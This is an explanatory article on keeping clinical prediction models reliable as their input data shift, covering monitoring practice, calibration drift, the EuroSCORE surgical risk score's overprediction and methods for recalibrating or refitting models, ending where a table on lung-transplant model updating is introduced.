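# Keeping a Live Predictive Model Reliable as Its Inputs Change

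## How a predictive model is kept in working order

A predictive model is a rule that a computer derives from past records and that turns the facts of a new case into a probability or a forecast. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and hospitals use them to identify patients who are likely to get worse. The facts that go into the model are its inputs, and the event or quantity it predicts is the outcome. The rule usually stays fixed between versions, but the cases it is applied to change. For example, a hospital's patients grow older, its doctors adopt new treatments, or a laboratory starts to report a blood test in a different unit. Any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use is a distribution shift. To keep a model reliable despite such shifts, people follow a maintenance cycle. They test the model before release, monitor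 it in use, look for the cause when its predictions get worse, repair it or switch it off, and test it again before putting it back into use.

### From the first test to the repair

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme of this kind that the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto has run since 2023. One of its projects is a model that predicts which children with cancer will vomit, a side effect of treatment that patients dread and hospitals control badly. The model uses data from the electronic health record, including diagnoses, medicines and laboratory results. A high score should prompt staff to bring the child's anti-sickness medicine into line with published guidelines, which seldom happens in ordinary care.

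Robustness checks before release test how the model performs on data that differ in a stated way from its training data, such as data from a later year, another hospital or a single group of patients. The Toronto team breaks its results down by sex, age group, language, neighbourhood income and other characteristics. It also looks for inputs that would not yet exist when the model makes its prediction. If a nurse takes a temperature at nine o'clock and types it in at eleven, the live model cannot use the reading until eleven, so the training data must reflect that delay. In a subtler case, the team planned to predict which heart patients would die or receive a transplant, then realised that every transplant patient had already been on the waiting list, which anyone could look up. It changed the outcome to death or joining the list.

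The last check before release is a silent trial. The model runs on current patients' data in the real system, but their clinicians do not see its output. How long the trial takes depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts.

People set limits on the model before it goes into use. One is the alert threshold, the probability above which the model flags a patient. Yan and colleagues show its effect with an illustrative project of 930 cases over ten months, 205 of which had the outcome. With the threshold at 0.19, the model raises 494 alerts and catches 154 of the 205, so roughly one alert in three is right. At 0.59, it raises only 72 alerts, more than half of them right, and misses 166 of the 205. The better setting depends on how the alerts are used. If every alert calls in a scarce specialist, clinicians may prefer the higher threshold and accept the misses.

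Another limit is a minimum level of performance. The clinical team might decide, for instance, to adjust the model once its sensitivity (the share of true outcomes it detects) drops below a chosen value. That value is probably easier to agree on before the model is failing and someone wants to defend it.

Monitoring means regularly comparing a live model's inputs, outputs and results with what the people who maintain it expected. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an extension of testing, because no set of tests before release can cover every situation. Every night, the Toronto system compares the past month's inputs and predictions with those from development, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that equals zero when they are identical. The team also tracks how many values are missing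 or out of range, and measures performance against actual outcomes. Stanford Health Care uses a broader framework, described in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It covers the system's integrity and impact as well as its performance, and it starts from the specific actions that staff must take when something goes wrong.

Even a complete set of outcomes can be misleading for any model whose predictions people act on. Suppose the model flags a child as likely to vomit, the nurses change the medicine, and the child does not vomit. In the records this looks like a false alarm, though the prediction may have been right and the treatment may have worked. Yan and colleagues regard the problem as an open research question.

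When a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to find the cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from online retail, where a model predicts which customers will leave and page visits by younger users suddenly drop. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineer can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger customers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. A change in the data format may also have corrupted the feed. The alert looks the same in all three cases, and the wrong response can do damage. For example, retraining on a corrupted feed would build the corruption into the model.

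People still do most of the work of investigating faults, although software does most of the detecting and alerting. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources and found that the most commonly reported difficulty was locating the root cause of a fault, which 31 sources mentioned. Gaps in skills and organisation came next, with 30.

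The right fix depends largely on the cause. A broken data feed needs repair, but the model can stay as it is. If the model still ranks cases well but its probabilities run too high or too low, it may be enough to recalibrate it, which means adjusting its output with a simple formula and leaving the model itself unchanged. Refitting goes further and re-estimates the model's weights on newer data. Rebuilding produces a new model with newly chosen inputs or a new model type. The team can also restrict the model to patients for whom it still works, or switch it off. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a governance review, bases the choice among review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal on the level of risk.

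*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a trade-off in which too much retraining can destabilise a model and too little lets its performance decay. Any repair produces a model that nobody has tested, so it goes through the checks again before release. Yan and colleagues expect some of their models to have a limited life, because the damage is beyond repair, a better method has become available, or clinical practice has changed and made the prediction useless.

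### Which changes do harm

Whether a shift matters depends on which part of the data has moved. Write x for the inputs of a case and y for its outcome. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome, and it splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

The first factor, P(x), is the mix of cases. The second, P(y | x), is the chance of the outcome for a case with given inputs, which the model estimates. In a covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Writers on monitoring often say "drift" where statisticians say "shift", so a covariate shift is also called data drift or feature drift.

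The quality of a model's predictions depends on discrimination and calibration, and a model can lose one while keeping the other. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a random case with the outcome scores above a random case without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients to whom it gives a 20% risk will have the outcome. When a model's calibration worsens over time although the model has not changed, statisticians call this calibration drift.

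In an invented example of 1,000 patients, 800 have a 5% risk and 200 have a 20% risk. The model predicts each patient's risk correctly and flags everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more. Each group has 40 outcomes, so the mean risk is 8%. Then either the mix changes to 500 patients of each kind, or the mix stays the same and both risks halve, perhaps because treatment has improved.

| | At the start | The mix changes | Both risks halve |
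|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with low / high predicted risk | 800 / 200 | 500 / 500 | 800 / 200 |
| True risk in the two groups | 5% / 20% | 5% / 20% | 2.5% / 10% |
| Outcomes the model predicts | 80 | 125 | 80 |
| Outcomes that occur | 80 | 125 | 40 |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Patients the model flags | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged patients who have the outcome | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The change of mix is a covariate shift. It raises the mean risk from 8% to 12.5%, but every prediction stays correct. The halving of the risks is a concept shift. It leaves the inputs and the model's outputs unchanged, but every prediction is now double the true risk. A monitor that compares only inputs will react to the harmless covariate shift and miss the harmful concept shift. Checking the outputs as well does not help, because they change only when the inputs do. The AUROC would not reveal the problem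 either, because the high-risk group is still the riskier one and the ranking therefore holds.

Only comparing predicted with observed outcomes reveals the second change. Among a thousand patients, the model predicts 80 outcomes and 40 occur. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, which would typically move the count by about eight in either direction. After the first hundred patients, the comparison would be 8 against 4, which could easily be due to chance. Nobody can make the comparison until the outcomes are known, which takes months for some models.

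Even a "harmless" change of mix can still cause problems. The model's predictions stay accurate, but the number of patients it flags rises from 200 to 500, which is a problem for a ward with staff for only 200 alerts. The predictions stay accurate only because the model was right about each group separately. A cruder model that gave all 1,000 patients the average risk of 8% would have correctly predicted 80 outcomes at the start, but it would still predict 80 after the change of mix, when 125 would occur.

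The example also shows that the right repair depends on which risks have changed. Halving every prediction, a simple form of recalibration, would correct the last column. But if the risk had fallen only in the high-risk group, from 20% to 10%, halving every prediction would have made the correct 5% prediction for the other 800 patients too low, and the people maintaining the model would have had to refit it.

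Real shifts are rarely this simple. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a 2025 study, followed a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospital admission or death. Between 2016 and 2021, those outcomes became less common. A smaller share of flagged patients went on to have them, and the score wrongly flagged more of the low-risk patients. The last column of the table shows the same pattern, with the share of correct flags falling from 20% to 10% and false alarms rising from 160 to 180. But the mix of patients also changed in those years, most sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic, so both factors of P(x, y) may well have changed together.

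All of this work rests on the assumption that future cases will behave as the recorded ones did. Formally, this means that P(y | x) is the same in future use as in the past data for every x the model meets. Wherever someone relies on an average from past tests, such as an AUROC, it also means that P(x) is the same. Leest and colleagues write more loosely that a machine learning system "relies on the stability of the past".

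### How common monitoring is

The best figures on how predictive models are used and evaluated come from American hospitals, because the American Hospital Association surveys them every year about their information technology. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers of 2,425 hospitals in *Health Affairs* in 2025. According to a University of Minnesota summary, about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, most often to predict the course of an inpatient's illness. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that these evaluations used the hospital's own data.

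These numbers do not measure monitoring, because the 2023 questionnaire did not cover what hospitals did after launching a model. The 2024 questionnaire did, and *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), published for the US government, reports the answers. Among hospitals with predictive models, 79% said they evaluated or monitored them after launch, but only 58% said they did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% said they did not know.

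The 79% probably makes the hospitals look more diligent than they are. The question asked about "evaluation or monitoring" together, so a single check some weeks after launch would seem to count. About half of the hospitals responded, usually through one person, typically the chief information officer, and nobody verified the answers. The 18% is also notable because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT.

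In the same brief, Chang and colleagues report that 63% of hospitals with predictive models checked all or most of them for accuracy in 2023, and 44% did so for bias. Including hospitals that checked only some or a few models raises the shares to 80% and 73%. Nong's figures of 61% and 44% therefore seem to cover only hospitals that checked all or most of their models. In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system had predictive models in their electronic records, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Independent hospitals were also less likely to report checking accuracy and bias locally. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that, in the 2025 survey, roughly two thirds of all hospitals used predictive models.

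Published accounts suggest that few clinical prediction models are updated after launch. In *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 models that had reached clinical use, drawn from articles published between 2010 and the start of 2024. Developers had assessed calibration for 32% of the models, and 27% had gone through external validation, a test on data from somewhere other than the model's place of origin. Only seven models (13%) had been updated after launch, four of them by recalibration. The true share could be higher, since some hospitals may not have published their updates. The low rate of calibration assessment is harder to excuse, because without an initial measurement, hospitals cannot tell how far a model's calibration has drifted.

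Reviews of the wider medical literature reach similar conclusions. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) covers 25 earlier reviews and finds that nearly everyone recommends monitoring, but that methods, thresholds for action and responses remain poorly standardised. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), the same group found 18 empirical studies of what happens to medical AI after development. Only some of these monitored a system in live use, and this direct evidence comes disproportionately from radiology and rich countries.

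Evidence on whether monitoring works is even thinner outside medicine. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources in 2026, of which 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Forty-five of those 78 offered no formal evaluation, 24 tested the method or tool offline or under controlled conditions, and nine tested it in live production. Many of the unevaluated sources are vendors' web pages, and about half of all the sources deal with text-generating systems, where formal evaluation is least common, so the record for predictive models alone may be somewhat better.

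The review also counted what the sources monitor, and changes in the inputs are among the most common targets. Concept drift is the rarest, with two of the 94 sources monitoring it. This is the kind of change that halved the true risks in the last column of the table, leaving every prediction twice as high as it should have been. The count overstates the neglect, because many more sources track predictive performance. That tracking would reveal such an error once the outcomes came in, provided that someone was checking calibration as well as ranking.

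## EuroSCORE: a surgical risk score that slowly went out of date

EuroSCORE, the European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation, estimates an adult's chance of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Its predictions drifted away from the true death rates for more than a decade while surgeons around the world kept using them. British hospitals report their heart operations to a national registry, so researchers could follow the drift year by year. Few models are easier to monitor, because death is a clear outcome and hospitals usually know within weeks whether a patient has died.

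### How the score works and what people used it for

The original 1999 score came from a European database of patients who had their operations by the end of 1995, according to *EuroSCORE II* (Nashef, Roques and colleagues, 2012), which introduced its successor. *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, a 2026 review, gives the total as 14,781 patients from 128 centres in eight countries. The original score is simple enough to work out at the bedside. Each risk factor carries points, and the total is the predicted risk of death in percent. A patient gets one point for every five years of age above 60, counting part of five years as a full five, two points for badly impaired kidneys and two for any operation other than a coronary bypass alone. A 72-year-old with badly impaired kidneys who needs a new valve therefore scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, a predicted risk of 7%.

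The points were slightly off even in the data they came from. Among the 4,529 patients with a score of one or two, 0.8% died against a prediction of about 1.3%, as the original paper, *European system for cardiac operative risk evaluation (EuroSCORE)*, reports. For very sick patients the points came out too low, so in 2003 the developers published a second version that uses logistic regression. This works with the odds of death, p/(1 − p), and their natural logarithm, the logit:

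logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a risk factor and each β is its weight. The intercept β₀ sets the general level of risk. Adding to the logit multiplies the odds, so risk factors compound in this version, whereas the points-based version adds them.

The EuroSCORE website describes two uses. Patients and doctors consult the prediction when deciding on surgery, and analysts compare a hospital's deaths with the number the model predicts. The second use mattered a great deal in Britain, which has published death rates by named hospital since 2001 and by named surgeon since 2005 (Hickey, Cosgriff and Bridgewater, 2013, *Monitoring performance of cardiac surgery*). Raw death rates would penalise surgeons who accept the sickest patients. Dividing observed deaths by predicted deaths corrects for that, and a ratio below 1 looks like good surgery.

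A death rate below the predicted one may also mean that the predictions are too high. Hickey and colleagues reproduce a page of the *Guardian* from March 2005 on which two hospitals, Papworth and Sheffield, listed each surgeon's bypass deaths next to the mean EuroSCORE prediction. Seventeen of the 18 surgeons had a lower death rate than predicted, and the other had only 57 operations listed. A standard that nearly every surgeon beats is probably too lenient, although they may all have been excellent. The same page included a warning that an older score, Parsonnet, overestimated deaths and so might make surgeons look better than they were. EuroSCORE was supposed to be the stricter alternative. A year later the London heart surgeon Bruce Keogh (2006), in *Logistic, additive or historical*, judged that neither version of EuroSCORE was still robust enough for comparing individual surgeons.

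### Why predictions rose while deaths fell

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) summarises the fullest record of the drift, which covers 317,292 operations between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the logistic EuroSCORE's mean predicted risk of death rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* (Jones, Loubani and colleagues, 2021) gives yearly figures up to 2016 for British and Irish patients aged 70 and over. The ratios below are calculated from the two columns before them.

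| Patients | Years | Mean prediction | Deaths in hospital | Observed / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2001 to 2011 | 5.6% → 7.6% | 4.1% → 2.8% | 0.73 → 0.37 |
| Aged 70 to 79 | 2002 to 2016 | 7.9% → 10.6% | 5.1% → 3.0% | 0.65 → 0.28 |
| Aged 80 and over | 2002 to 2016 | 14.2% → 15.0% | 8.9% → 4.4% | 0.63 → 0.29 |
| Aged 80 and over, valve surgery only | 2002 to 2016 | 14.8% → 13.8% | 6.9% → 3.1% | 0.47 → 0.22 |

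Predictions rose because patients were older, more of them had recently had a heart attack, and fewer came for a bypass alone, which is the safest of these operations. This covariate shift alone would have raised the death rate in step with the predictions, from 4.1% to about 5.6%. The actual rate was 2.8%, so a concept shift had roughly halved the risk for patients with the same recorded inputs. The last row of the table comes closest to isolating the concept shift, since the predictions for these patients barely changed and their death rate still fell by more than half.

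Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare probably explain most of the fall. Jones and colleagues add that patients may have become fitter for their age. Surgeons may also have become more willing to accept risky patients as care improved, which would have raised the mean prediction further.

Some of the rise in predicted risk could also come from changes in how hospitals record risk factors. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a hospital may measure a model's inputs more carefully once it uses the model, and Nashef conceded at a conference in 2011 that "All models are subject to gaming". A hospital that records more risk factors for the same patients gets a higher prediction and a better ratio. But it can't easily inflate their ages, and age accounts for part of the shift.

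The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout the decade, with no systematic decline. Anyone who monitored only how well the score ranked patients would have concluded that it was still reliable.

An outdated score that predicts too many deaths makes every hospital look better than it is, including the bad ones. For example, a hospital with a typical mix of patients in 2011 might have a death rate of 5%, nearly twice the national rate of 2.8%. But the score predicts 7.6%, so the hospital's ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 0.66, and its surgeons appear to lose a third fewer patients than expected. Hickey and colleagues found that the unadjusted score would have put every hospital in the country below its target death rate, so the comparison could not identify one that needed help.

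### Four repairs, from shallow to deep

A repair can change a single number or the whole model. In the formulas below, p is the old prediction and p′ the new one.

| Repair | Formula | What the data must supply |
|---|---|---|
| New intercept | logit p′ = a + logit p | One number |
| New intercept and slope | logit p′ = a + b logit p | Two numbers |
| Refitting | logit p′ = γ₀ + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …, with the same x's | Every weight: 18 and an intercept for the logistic EuroSCORE |
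| Rebuilding | New x's, and perhaps a new type of model | Every weight, plus evidence on which inputs to use |

A new intercept corrects predictions that are consistently too high or too low. The quickest way to estimate it is to subtract the logit of the mean predicted risk from the logit of the observed death rate. For the British data at the end of the decade, logit(0.076) is −2.50 and logit(0.028) is −3.55, so the intercept, a, is about −1.05. Subtracting 1.05 from a logit multiplies the odds by 0.35. If the old score gives a patient a 20% risk, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.0875, a risk of about 8%. Someone told 20% may refuse an operation that they would accept at 8%.

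Matching the means this way is only approximate because the logit is nonlinear, so adding a to the logit of each patient's risk does not change the logit of the mean risk by exactly a. Suppose 80% of patients have a predicted risk of 3% and the other 20% have a predicted risk of 26%. The mean is 7.6%, as in the real data. Applying a = −1.05 to each patient lowers these risks to 1.1% and 11%, and the new mean is 3.05%, still above the target of 2.8%. Reaching the target requires an a of about −1.14, which gives the patient rated at 20% a new risk of 7.4%. Statisticians avoid the error by estimating a from individual patients' records, which makes the total of the new predictions equal the number of deaths.

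Re-estimating the intercept *a* needs little data. When deaths are rare, its standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of deaths. A typical hospital in the British registry did around 900 operations a year, with about 25 deaths, so a year of its own data gives a standard error of about 0.2, or 20% of the odds. For the whole country, with nearly 900 deaths a year, the standard error is about 3% of the odds. A new intercept also leaves the ranking of patients by risk unchanged, which *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, a 2023 study, counts as an advantage because it is less confusing for users.

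Adding a slope helps when predictions are wrong by different amounts at the two ends of the scale. A slope b above 1 spreads the predictions out, and one below 1 draws them together. The order of patients again stays the same as long as b is positive. Neither repair can fix an individual weight.

Refitting can change each weight separately, but the results may be erratic. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* tested three of the repairs on a model that predicts complications after lung surgery, using data from Chinese patients. A new intercept lowered every logit by 0.65. Adding a slope multiplied every weight by 1.34. Refitting changed the weight for open-chest surgery from 0.50 to −0.92, so it raised the odds of complications by almost two thirds in the old model but cut them by 60% in the refitted one. Surgical practice in China may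 differ enough to explain the reversal, or the new weight may be mostly noise. The AUROC hardly improved, from 0.694 to 0.703, and its confidence interval was more than ten times as wide as the gain.

Van Calster and colleagues cite rules of thumb that even testing such a model requires at least 100 to 200 deaths. A single hospital with 25 deaths a year would need four years to reach 100, and by then its early cases would be going out of date. In practice, hospitals can recalibrate the model themselves but need a national registry to refit it. Researchers working with Veterans Affairs data later built this trade-off into a procedure that chooses automatically among repairs.

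### Refitting once a year or continuously

The British registry was large enough to compare ways of keeping the weights current. *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2013) started from the operations of 2001 and 2002, kept EuroSCORE's risk factors, and followed the weights up to 2011 under four policies. The first left the model unchanged. The second, periodic refitting, re-estimated all the weights at fixed intervals, such as every year, using only that period's operations. The third used a rolling window of the latest two years of data, which moved forward a year at a time. The fourth and most elaborate, dynamic logistic regression, updated the weights every month.

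*Dynamic clinical prediction models for cardiac surgery*, the team's conference slides, sets out how the monthly updating works. It assumes that each weight drifts a little between one month and the next:

βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + δ

Here δ is a small random change. Each month, Bayesian updating combines the previous month's estimate and its margin of error with the new month's deaths. Allowing larger values of δ makes the weights respond faster to new data but also makes them noisier. A risk factor with only a few cases a month keeps most of its old weight, whereas a yearly refit would have to estimate that weight from scratch.

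The intercept fell steadily over the decade, as expected when overall risk declines. The weights for emergency surgery and for a heart wall ruptured by a heart attack stayed fairly stable, but those for a weak left ventricle and for surgery on the thoracic aorta fell below their starting values. Updating only the intercept would therefore have left the score overestimating the risk of aortic surgery, and a hospital that did a lot of it would still have looked better than it was.

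Hickey and colleagues concluded that either periodic refitting or a dynamic model is necessary. They preferred the dynamic model because it updates smoothly and gives insight into individual risk factors, though they acknowledged that it is harder to run. When drift is this slow, choosing between the two probably matters less than using one of them. If risk halves in ten years, it falls by about 7% a year, so a model built on last year's operations will predict about 7% too many deaths this year. By April 2010, the model that was never updated was predicting 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred.

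Later comparisons mostly agree. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a study protocol, cites work by Siregar and colleagues in which updating the weights and dynamic updating brought similar improvements. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports simulations in which regular updates worked better than a single update, and Bayesian updating worked best when data were scarce and new inputs had appeared. On that study's real data, where the outcome was rare and conditions changed fast, no method outperformed the others.

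### EuroSCORE II

The score's developers, Nashef and colleagues, chose to rebuild it using data on 22,381 operations from 154 hospitals in 43 countries, all performed within twelve weeks in 2010. In this group 3.9% of patients died, while the old logistic score predicted 7.57%. The new model measures kidney function by how fast the kidneys clear creatinine from the blood, distinguishes four degrees of urgency and counts how many major procedures an operation combines. Surgeons had complained that the old score gave a single valve replacement the same risk as two valves and three bypasses. The team dropped a ruptured heart wall as a risk factor because only two patients had one and neither died.

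The team tested the model on a random quarter of the patients, held back for this purpose. It predicted that 3.95% of them would die, and 4.18% did, which is good agreement. But these patients came from the same hospitals and the same twelve weeks as the others, so the test could not show how the model would do in another year or country. Its AUROC was 0.81, against 0.79 for the old score on the full data, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement was therefore in calibration, and a new intercept on the old score would probably have achieved much of it. Jones and colleagues report that the British national audit took this approach and kept recalibrating the original score. Nashef and colleagues wrote that "No model is future-proof" and had already begun work on EuroSCORE III.

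In the Netherlands, EuroSCORE II predicted too many deaths. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (Cardiothoracic Surgery Registration Committee of the Netherlands Heart Registration, 2023) reports quarterly checks of the model from 2013 to 2019, covering 103,404 operations in total. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths ranged from 0.50 to 0.95, and the AUROC never fell below 0.82. With roughly 100 deaths a quarter, chance would typically move the ratio by about a tenth of its value, so some of that variation is probably real. The patients also changed, with planned operations falling from 75% to 54% of the total. But the variation alone doesn't show that the model got worse over time, and it was already predicting too many deaths in 2013, only three years after its data were collected. Dutch hospitals may have had lower death rates than the 43-country average from the start.

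An earlier Dutch study seems to contradict this, but the ratio it reports is weak evidence about calibration. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* (Hogervorst, Rosseel and colleagues, 2018) found that the model underestimated deaths at one hospital between 2012 and 2014, with a ratio of observed to predicted mortality of 1.50. The study calculated this by dividing the death rate of 2.4% by the median prediction of 1.6%. Only the mean prediction corresponds to an expected number of deaths, and a few very sick patients pull the mean well above the median.

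At a hospital in Bogotá, EuroSCORE II did err in the other direction, predicting too few deaths. Rodríguez-Lima, Garzón-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk*, followed 1,486 operations from 2019 to early 2026. EuroSCORE II predicted that 3.1% of the patients would die, but 7.9% did, 2.5 times as many. The calibration slope was 1.04, close to the ideal of 1, so the error was mainly a uniform shift in the log-odds of death. The fitted intercept correction was 1.03, slightly more than the gap between the log-odds of the observed and predicted death rates, which is just under 1.

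### Change over time and change of place

Britain's ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.37 within ten years, so this drift is a change over time. The Bogotá gap looks like a difference between places, because it was already present in 2019, the study's first year, and showed no significant trend afterwards. In that year, when the Dutch and Colombian records overlap, EuroSCORE II predicted too many deaths in the Netherlands and too few in Bogotá, and the model's ageing cannot explain simultaneous errors in opposite directions.

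Errors caused by a model's age and by its use in a new place can also cancel each other out. The 1999 points score, which had long predicted too many deaths in Europe, was more accurate in Bogotá than its replacement, with a ratio of 1.50 overall and 1.03 for bypass surgery alone. Its slope of 1.94 shows that this was a coincidence, because the score separated low-risk and high-risk patients far too little. Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues warn against mistaking the result for good performance.

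Van Calster and colleagues argue from cases like these that no prediction model is ever finally validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. For a model of death from COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, they report that the ratio in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89. Measurements can also vary within a single study. In one study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as taking hormones ranged from about 0 to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because clinicians disagreed about what counted. Hospitals still have to decide whether to use a model, and Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results from dozens of recent and varied settings would be very reassuring. They advise testing a model locally before using it and monitoring it afterwards.

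A local test can find a gap without explaining it. One possible cause, as *Against reflexive recalibration* points out, is that a hospital records an input differently from the model's developers. In Bogotá, the registry flagged few patients with poor mobility or diseased arteries outside the heart, which would make predictions too low. Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues tried other ways of coding the inputs and filling in missing data, but the ratio stayed between 2.37 and 3.05. They could not tell whether the extra deaths were due to the altitude of 2,600 metres, the 81% of operations that were urgent, delays in reaching surgery or the care itself.

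That uncertainty matters less for advising patients. Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues estimated a new intercept from the operations of 2019 to 2021, which included 58 deaths, and tested it on later patients. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths fell from 2.97 to 1.33, and re-estimating all the weights added little improvement. Nashef and colleagues recommend a simpler correction, multiplying each prediction by the hospital's own ratio. This works tolerably when the ratio is below 1, but in Bogotá it would raise the highest prediction from 52.8% to an impossible 132%, whereas the new intercept raises it to 76%.

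If each hospital recalibrates the score to its own results, the score can't be used to compare hospitals, because every hospital's ratio of observed to expected deaths moves to about 1. Analysts have to use one standard for all of them, as the British audit does when it recalibrates nationally. In Bogotá, a locally corrected score would give patients a more accurate estimate of their risk, but it would also make 7.9% the expected death rate, even if better care could lower it.

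## Veterans Affairs hospitals: when to raise an alarm and which repair to choose

EuroSCORE drifted for more than a decade before its developers replaced it. Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues at Vanderbilt University have tried to shorten such delays with software that detects when a model is losing calibration and determines how much of the model to change. Much of their evidence comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which treats veterans in all 50 states and collects their records in one national database.

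### Seven models of the same risk

The group first asked whether some types of model go out of date faster than others. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) used the VA's 2003 hospital admissions to build seven models that predict which patients will have a sudden loss of kidney function during their stay. They then applied each model, unchanged, to admissions from the next nine years. Some of the models were regressions, which add up weighted inputs as the logistic EuroSCORE does. Others used machine learning, including a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a neural network. All seven were trained on the same patients and tested on the same later ones, so any difference in drift must come from the method.

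Van Calster and colleagues report that every model ranked patients by risk about as well as before, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75. But calibration worsened, and all seven models increasingly overpredicted kidney injury as its rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions. Over the same period, the patient population grew older, and more patients had diabetes or a history of cancer. A model that kept predicting the 2003 average would have predicted 24% too many injuries by the end.

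The regression models overpredicted more as the years passed, while the random forest's and neural network's overprediction stayed small and stable. These two models also stayed calibrated over ranges of risk that included more of the patients. Davis and colleagues linked the general overprediction to the falling injury rate, and the differences between methods to changes in how the inputs related to injury.

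*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a companion study of deaths within 30 days of admission, also compared seven models and found that their ranking of patients by risk stayed stable over time while their calibration worsened. The random forest and the neural network drifted less than most of the regressions, but a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero during fitting, did about as well as the forest. This complicates the comparison between regression and machine learning. In this study, the models that drifted less were less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients, perhaps because they fitted each kind of patient better to begin with.

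Davis concluded that regressions need more frequent checks than random forests, but random forests still need checking. In the group's later work on surgery, random forests needed up to six recalibrations in ten years, and a good fit to past patients offers no protection against a concept shift.

### The smallest sufficient repair

Once a model has drifted, the people who maintain it have to choose among the repairs described for EuroSCORE, which range from a new intercept to a full refit. In *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) presented a statistical test for making this choice that works for both regression and machine-learning models.

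The procedure uses recent patients whose outcomes are known. It fits each candidate repair to a random draw of these patients, then scores it, along with the unchanged model, on the patients left out of the draw. Scoring on left-out patients is necessary because a full refit nearly always looks best on the data used to fit it. Repeating the draws shows how much the scores vary by chance. The recommended choice is the simplest option, including no change, that is not significantly less accurate than the best one.

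In the lecture *Updating risk prediction models*, the statistician Jean Feng gives an example that compares three repairs with a completely new model. Each comparison has a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the repair and the new model were equally good. Adjusting only the baseline risk gives p = 0.001, so it is clearly worse than the new model. Shifting and scaling the predictions (a new intercept and slope) gives 0.06, and revising some of the weights gives 0.1. Neither is significantly worse at the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the rule chooses the simpler of the two, shifting and scaling.

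In simulations, the test of Davis and colleagues mostly recommended no update when nothing had changed, a new intercept when the outcome had become more or less common, and a refit when the effects of the inputs had changed. On VA data, it sometimes recommended simpler updates than later performance justified, because with few recent patients almost no repair is worse than the best by a statistically significant margin.

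An older procedure, the "closed test" in Vergouwe (2017), similarly requires strong evidence that the inputs' effects have changed before a model is revised rather than recalibrated. The test first compares a refitted model with the original, and keeps the original unless the refit beats it. If the refit is better, the test compares it with the original given a new intercept, then with the original given a new intercept and slope. It selects the first of these that the refit fails to beat, or the refit if it beats both.

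### What happened with lung transplants

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), a group from outside Vanderbilt, compared the main updating strategies in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*. They used a model that estimates whether a patient will survive the first year after a lung transplant. American doctors use such a model to help decide who receives donor lungs. They built their version on transplants from 2007 to 2009, when 17.8% of patients died within a year. They then followed 10,948 transplants from 2010 to 2015, when 13.2% died within a year, and updated the model either every quarter or at longer intervals.

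The table gives results for quarterly updates and for updates every two years, each using only the data since the last update. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a slope near zero means the predictions are far too extreme.

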